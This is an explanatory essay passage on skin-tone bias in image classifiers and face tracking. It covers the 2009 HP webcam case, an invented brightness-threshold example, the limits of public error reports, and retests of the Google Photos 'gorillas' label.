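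Skin color can affect a classifier's answers even if no developer programmed it to use skin color, because the classifier analyzes pixels and skin color changes them. Yet in Kayser-Bril's *Unchecked use of computer vision by police carries high risks of discrimination*, a company that sells video analysis to police argues that its software cannot discriminate because skin tone is not one of its variables.

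### A webcam that lost one face

In December 2009, two store employees posted a video about an HP computer whose webcam was supposed to follow a person's face as it moved. The webcam followed Wanda, who is white, but stopped when Desi, who is Black, entered the picture. DaniWeb's *'Our Laptops Aren't Racist,' HP Says* notes that the room, angle and lighting were the same for both.

Face tracking resembles image classification in that the software must determine whether part of a picture shows a face. HP explained that its software measured the contrast between the eyes and the upper cheek and nose, and might have difficulty with "insufficient foreground lighting". The company directed users to a help page on camera settings.

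Ferguson, writing for the technology site eWeek, pointed out that the video alone did not show how often the two had tried or whether the computer was faulty. Other people's tests made a single faulty computer an unlikely explanation. Consumerist's *Consumer Reports Tests "Racist" HP Webcam* (2009) summarizes one test, in which the webcam needed light on the face and people with darker skin seemed to have to sit closer. TIME's *Are Face-Detection Cameras Racist?* reports that two Sony cameras also tended to miss people with dark skin.

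In the most informative test, a reporter tried another HP model with two colleagues. Laptop Mag's *HP Face Tracking Software Not Racist, Just Contrast Challenged* describes what happened when the reporter changed the backlight correction setting, which made the picture much brighter.

| Backlight correction | Reporter | White colleague | Black colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest setting | tracked | tracked | tracked |
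| Off | tracked | tracked | not tracked |

The last column supports HP's explanation, because a brighter picture solved the problem. But the bottom row shows that the same setting in the same room worked for two people and failed for the third. Laptop Mag concluded that the cause was lighting, not race. A test of three people is too small to prove that skin color made the difference, but dim light alone cannot explain why only one of them lost tracking.

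An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a program recognizes a face only if the cheek is at least 10 steps brighter than the area around the eyes, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. For simplicity, each pixel's value is the light level multiplied by the share of light the skin reflects. On the lighter face, the cheek reflects 60% and the eye area 30%. On the darker face, the cheek reflects 20% and the eye area 10%.

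| Light level | Difference, lighter face | Difference, darker face | Faces found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60 | 20 | both |
| 60 | 18 | 6 | lighter face only |
| 30 | 9 | 3 | neither |

At a light level of 60, more light would help the person with the darker face, but the program also works less well for that person, who needs three times as much light. The requirement of 10 steps is a design choice. On both faces the cheek is twice as bright as the eye area, so a program that used this ratio would treat them the same, at least until grain made the darker picture unreliable. Dim lighting explains why tracking fails, but not why the developers chose a method that fails earlier for some people, or whether they knew it would.

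HP told TIME that the software used "standard algorithms" but would not discuss how it had tested the webcam. A fair test would gradually dim the light for many people with different skin tones and record the light level at which tracking failed for each. If darker-skinned people consistently lost tracking earlier, HP's explanation would be correct but incomplete.

### Why public reports cannot give error rates

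The number of public reports about an error depends on more than how often it happens:

number of reports = number of photographs × error rate × chance that someone notices and reports an error

Suppose people take a billion photographs with an app and post ten examples of an error. The error might affect one photograph in a million, with one case in 100 posted, or one in 1,000, with one case in 100,000 posted. Both scenarios would produce ten posts, although the error is a thousand times as common in the second scenario.

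How likely people are to report an error depends heavily on its type. A sheep labeled "cat" is funny enough to share, but one labeled "goat" probably isn't. Offensive labels also attract attention, and rightly, because they can do harm even when they are rare. Some errors never become public because users don't notice them, including many of the wrong grocery labels and perhaps some of the wrong bird labels given to beginners. A collection of public cases will therefore contain too many striking errors and too few ordinary ones.

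A user's report can show that an error is possible and, if it compares two pictures that differ in only one way, what caused the error in that case. Reports are particularly useful when they involve a condition nobody had thought to test. ObjectNet varied the room, the rotation and the camera angle, but did not compare the same object in hands of different colors. The webcam video made people ask whether a lighting problem affected everyone equally, which a single average accuracy cannot show.

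One blind user interviewed had a T-shirt with a picture of an Apsara, a dancer from Cambodian culture, and Seeing AI described the dancer as an animal. The participant knew this was wrong because none of their shirts had an animal on it. A test set with no Cambodian clothing or art would not have revealed the error, even if the researchers had varied the lighting and camera angle.

### Testing an old case again

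Commercial services change, so an old report may not describe what a service does now. In *Shifting Our Awareness, Taking Back Tags*, Barlas, Krahn and colleagues repeated tests of commercial image-labeling services after three years to see how the services' descriptions of people had changed. Repeating a test is easy if the original pictures are available, but an error can disappear even if the classifier has not improved.

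In the clearest example, Google Photos labeled pictures of a Black software developer and a friend "gorillas" in 2015. Google apologized and stopped returning the label, even for pictures of real gorillas. The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) reports that the app still didn't return it eight years later. Users could not tell from the label's absence whether the underlying classifier still made the same mistake.

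If someone retests the thermometer pictures today and neither gets the label "gun", the classifier may have improved, or the service may be hiding uncertain answers. A picture of a real gun would show whether the service still uses the label. Photographing a hair dryer or a cordless drill in hands of different skin colors, with the same grip and light, would help show whether any improvement extends to objects other than the thermometer that made the news.
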